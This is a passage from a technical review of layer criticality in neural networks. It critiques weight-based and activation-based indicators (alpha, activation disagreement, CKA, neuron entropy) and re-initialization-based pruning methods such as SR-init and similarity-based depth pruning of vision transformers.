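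These correlations were bound to be close to zero. The starting weights and the new random weights come from the same distribution, so any metric computed from one layer's weights alone will be distributed the same way in both groups. Yet the network mostly works with the starting weights and fails with the new random ones. Any such metric would have failed this test, even one that perfectly measured what a trained layer had learned.

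A more direct test would compare each layer's criticality with the *α* of its *trained* weights. In these networks, the critical first layer has the highest average *α* (4.82, against 4.1 to 4.2 for the next four layers). However, it also has 784 inputs, while the other layers have 512, and the shape of a weight matrix may affect *α*. All the layers fall within the metric's good range, so its threshold doesn't distinguish them.

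In their 2026 paper, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that about one in six of 10,000 untrained, random layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs fell in this range. They also trained networks while holding *α* at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy.

They then tested a pretrained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, with ten new random draws for each layer. The mean rank correlation between *α* and accuracy was 0.006. The network's accuracy was 73.3% before any replacement, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

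| Layer replaced | Mean accuracy afterwards | Rank correlation between *α* and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| First convolution in a block | 2.5% | −0.18 |
| Second convolution in a block | 36.4% | −0.14 |
| Convolution on a skip connection | 15.8% | 0.63 |
| Classifier | 0.1% | 0.49 |

A convolution's position in its block predicts the damage much better than *α* does. The main skip connection is intact whether the first or the second convolution has random weights, so it can't explain the difference between 2.5% and 36.4%. The one fairly strong correlation comes from only three layers and may reflect other differences between them. Its sign is also the opposite of what the theory predicts, because the convolutions with a higher *α* did better.

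The ResNet-34 results also limit the claim that most ResNet layers are non-critical. Zhang and colleagues based that claim mainly on networks without batch normalization and on tests of whole blocks. In this ordinary ResNet-34, few of the first convolutions can have survived re-randomization.

### Indicators read from activations

Mason-Williams and colleagues had more success with activations, the numbers a layer outputs when the network processes images. For each unit, they counted how often it was active in either the original or the altered layer but not both. In the MNIST networks, this mismatch had a Spearman correlation of −0.776 and a Kendall's *τ* of −0.54 with accuracy.

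Those figures are weak evidence that activation disagreement ranks layers by criticality. An indicator could perfectly separate starting weights from new random weights but contain no information about differences within either group. With two groups of equal size, its Spearman correlation would be −0.75 and its Kendall's *τ* −0.50. Almost all of the agreement could therefore come from telling the two kinds of replacement apart. That ability is still useful, since *α* can't distinguish them.

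Mason-Williams and colleagues also replaced a layer's weights with values that combined the sizes of new random weights and the signs of the starting weights. The network did better than with entirely new weights, and the layer's outputs were closer to the originals. They see this as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's starting weights contain a smaller network that would reach full accuracy if trained alone.

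A simpler explanation is that copying the signs preserves most of the starting weights' pattern. For weights drawn uniformly around zero, copying only the signs gives weights that correlate at 0.75 with the originals. The layer then computes roughly the same mixtures as at the start of training, and the next layer can still use them.

Another way to compare activations is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). Let *X* and *Y* contain the activations of two networks for the same images, with one row per image and one column per channel, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

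$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 0 if the two sets of activations have no linear relationship, and 1 if they are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

Chatterji and colleagues used CKA to compare a trained ResNet-18 with the same network after rewinding one module. The networks' activations stayed similar when the module was non-critical and gradually became less similar when it was critical. Part of this agreement with criticality is unsurprising, because the network computes its answers from the last layer's activations. If a rewound network still gives the same answers, those activations have probably not changed much in ways that affect the answers.

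CKA measured immediately after the replaced layer can disagree completely with criticality. For example, a layer might have two channels, with the next layer using only the first. The first channel is 3 for a picture of a goldfish and −3 for a picture of a fire engine, and the second is always 0. The two kinds of picture are equally common.

- One replacement leaves the first channel alone and fills the second with random noise that has a standard deviation of 20. CKA falls to 0.02, but the network's output doesn't change at all.
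- Another replacement swaps the two channels. CKA stays at 1, but the next layer now receives only zeros and can't tell the pictures apart.

So a layer's representation can change greatly without making the layer critical, if later layers don't use the part that changed. This may also be why Mason-Williams and colleagues found CKA a worse predictor than activation disagreement. Activation disagreement compares each unit with its own earlier state, so it detects when units swap.

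A layer can also transform its *input* greatly and still be non-critical, as the upper layers of a VGG do with their random starting weights.

Layers can also be compared by how well they separate classes. In *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) studied how successive layers draw pictures of the same class together and push different classes apart. They found that deeper layers strengthen this separation considerably and are important for generalization. In the deeper models, however, the middle layers added little separation, and they see this as support for pruning those layers.

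The result for middle layers fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that resetting one later block of a ResNet-152 usually does little damage. The result for deep layers fits less well, because the upper layers of VGGs are non-critical and many stage 4 layers in the fifty ResNet-50s have low scores. But a layer can greatly improve class separation without changing the network's answers. Suppose two classes have averages of 2 and −2 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Separating them at zero misclassifies about 0.003% of images. If the next layer reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the variance within classes falls by a factor of 25, but accuracy can hardly improve.

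Zhou and colleagues also found that deeper layers are more susceptible to memorization, but Maini and colleagues found that rewinding the last few layers had little effect on memorized images. Both findings can be true if late layers make memorized images easier to separate but earlier layers have already stored enough information to classify them.

### Pruning by random re-initialization

If non-critical layers contribute little, engineers should be able to remove them. Tang, Lu and Xuan (2023), in *SR-init*, built a pruning method on this idea. SR stands for "stochastic re-initialization", which here means drawing new random weights, not restoring the original ones. The method works on whole residual blocks:

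1. Give one block new weights from its He initialization distribution and measure the drop in accuracy.
2. Restore the block and repeat the test for every other block.
3. Remove the blocks whose accuracy drop is below a chosen threshold, as long as the remaining blocks still fit together.
4. Fine-tune the smaller network.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning | Weights removed | Computation saved |
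|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 93.83% | 63.98% | 37.51% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 71.81% | 71.01% | 37.71% | 26.28% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.01% | 75.41% | 39.29% | 15.59% |

We can infer roughly which blocks Tang and colleagues removed from the savings they reported. In ResNet-50, the last two blocks of stage 4 and one later block of stage 3 together contain 39.3% of the weights, which matches the reported figure. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the figures match removing ten of the 27 blocks, seven of them from the last stage. Blocks near the output have many more channels, and therefore more weights, but they process smaller grids, so removing them saves a lot of memory but much less computation.

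This is weaker evidence than it first appears that criticality identifies layers a network can do without. On ResNet-50, even the least sensitive block was far from non-critical, since randomizing it lowered accuracy by 26.25 points. Randomizing the most sensitive block reduced accuracy to chance. Yet removing three blocks and then fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Part of the gap may come from noise that random weights add but deletion doesn't. Tang and colleagues don't specify what they did with the stored batch-normalization statistics, so an output of the wrong size may also account for some of the 26 points. The method could then keep a block that the network doesn't need, only because its random weights produce a large output.

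Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the rest. Tang and colleagues don't report accuracy after removing the blocks but before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the damage fine-tuning repaired. They also don't compare their choice of blocks with removing the same number at random.

On CIFAR-10, almost any choice of what to prune might have worked. A ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues trained from the start with only four of its sixteen blocks had an error just 0.83 points higher than the full network's. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, four other pruning methods brought ResNet-56 to between 93.27% and 93.75% on this dataset, although they used different criteria and removed different amounts. These results show that a smaller network can learn the task, but they provide little evidence about which criterion is best. The increase from 93.27% to 93.83% after pruning may also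 come from the additional training, so the unpruned network should be given the same additional training.

Tang and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that ResNet-50 relied on for pictures of two dogs. The maps still highlighted the dogs after they randomized the least sensitive block, but not after they randomized the most sensitive one. The first network had an accuracy of 49.44% and the second had 0.10%, so the maps add little to what the accuracies already show.

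### Removing a layer by removing its ReLU

Other pruning methods look for layers whose ReLUs no longer do anything useful. One indicator comes from batch normalization, which gives each channel a mean of about *β* and a standard deviation of about |*γ*|. If *β* is three times |*γ*| and the values follow a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of them are negative, so the ReLU leaves almost every value unchanged.

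Neuron entropy measures this from the activations. If a unit is active for a share *p* of inputs, its entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A unit that is active half the time has an entropy of 1, while one that is active 99.9% of the time has an entropy of about 0.01. A unit that is almost never active also has very low entropy, and it passes on nearly nothing.

These indicators can conflict with criticality, because a layer can be both critical and removable. If all the units in a layer are always active, an engineer can delete the ReLU and merge the layer with the next one, since two linear operations in a row are equivalent to one. The merged layer keeps everything the first layer learned, whereas randomizing the first layer's weights could wreck the network.

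A network may also need a layer's ReLU without needing its trained weights. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-152 did better on ImageNet with 46 frozen random blocks than without them, probably because of the blocks' mixing and their ReLUs. Criticality tests whether the network needs a layer's learned weights, while entropy tests whether it needs the ReLU, so entropy may matter more to someone who wants a shallower network.

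### Two warnings from transformers

Researchers who score transformer layers by the cosine similarity between input and output assume that a layer is unimportant if it barely changes the direction of its input. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can score arbitrarily low on this kind of measure and still be crucial. For example, if a layer changes (10, 0) to (10, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.995, but the network's prediction may depend entirely on the second number. In the language models they tested, the correlation between cosine similarity and the damage from removing a layer was often weak or moderate. They recommend measuring the drop in accuracy after removing the layer, even though this takes more computation.

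The other warning concerns missing baselines. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed the parts of vision transformers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, then trained a new classifier for five epochs. They compared this with removing the same number of parts at random, with three random draws per setting. Similarity-based selection did better in 37 of 46 comparisons, by an average of 5.3 points.

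The advantage of choosing blocks by similarity rather than at random depended heavily on the network. In ViT and SwinV2, two of the three models tested, similarity did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. In DINOv2, a much deeper model with 40 blocks, it did better in 14 of 22, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 16 DINOv2 blocks removed, random selection lost 0.83 points and similarity selection lost 3.36, though this was measured on only two datasets. All of DINOv2's blocks have a similarity of at least 0.93, so the score hardly distinguishes between them. Without the random baseline, the small losses in DINOv2 would have suggested that the selection method worked.

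Viespoli and Nanni also show how retraining can hide the damage from removing blocks. Removing four blocks from ViT reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 3.3% with the original classifier. With new classifiers trained for twelve other datasets, the same pruned network averaged 77.29%, compared with 79.31% for the intact one. Those datasets have at most 44 classes, so the tasks differ from ImageNet classification. But most of the useful information evidently survived the removal, even though the original classifier couldn't use it.

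The same baseline would take little compute for SR-init. ResNet-50 has twelve blocks that can be deleted, and there are 220 ways to choose three of them. Testing the network on 10,000 images with each group removed, without fine-tuning, would take 2.2 million forward passes, not much more than scoring all 54 layers. Researchers could then see where SR-init's choice ranks among the 220, and fine-tune a random sample of the pruned networks to check whether any advantage remains after further training.
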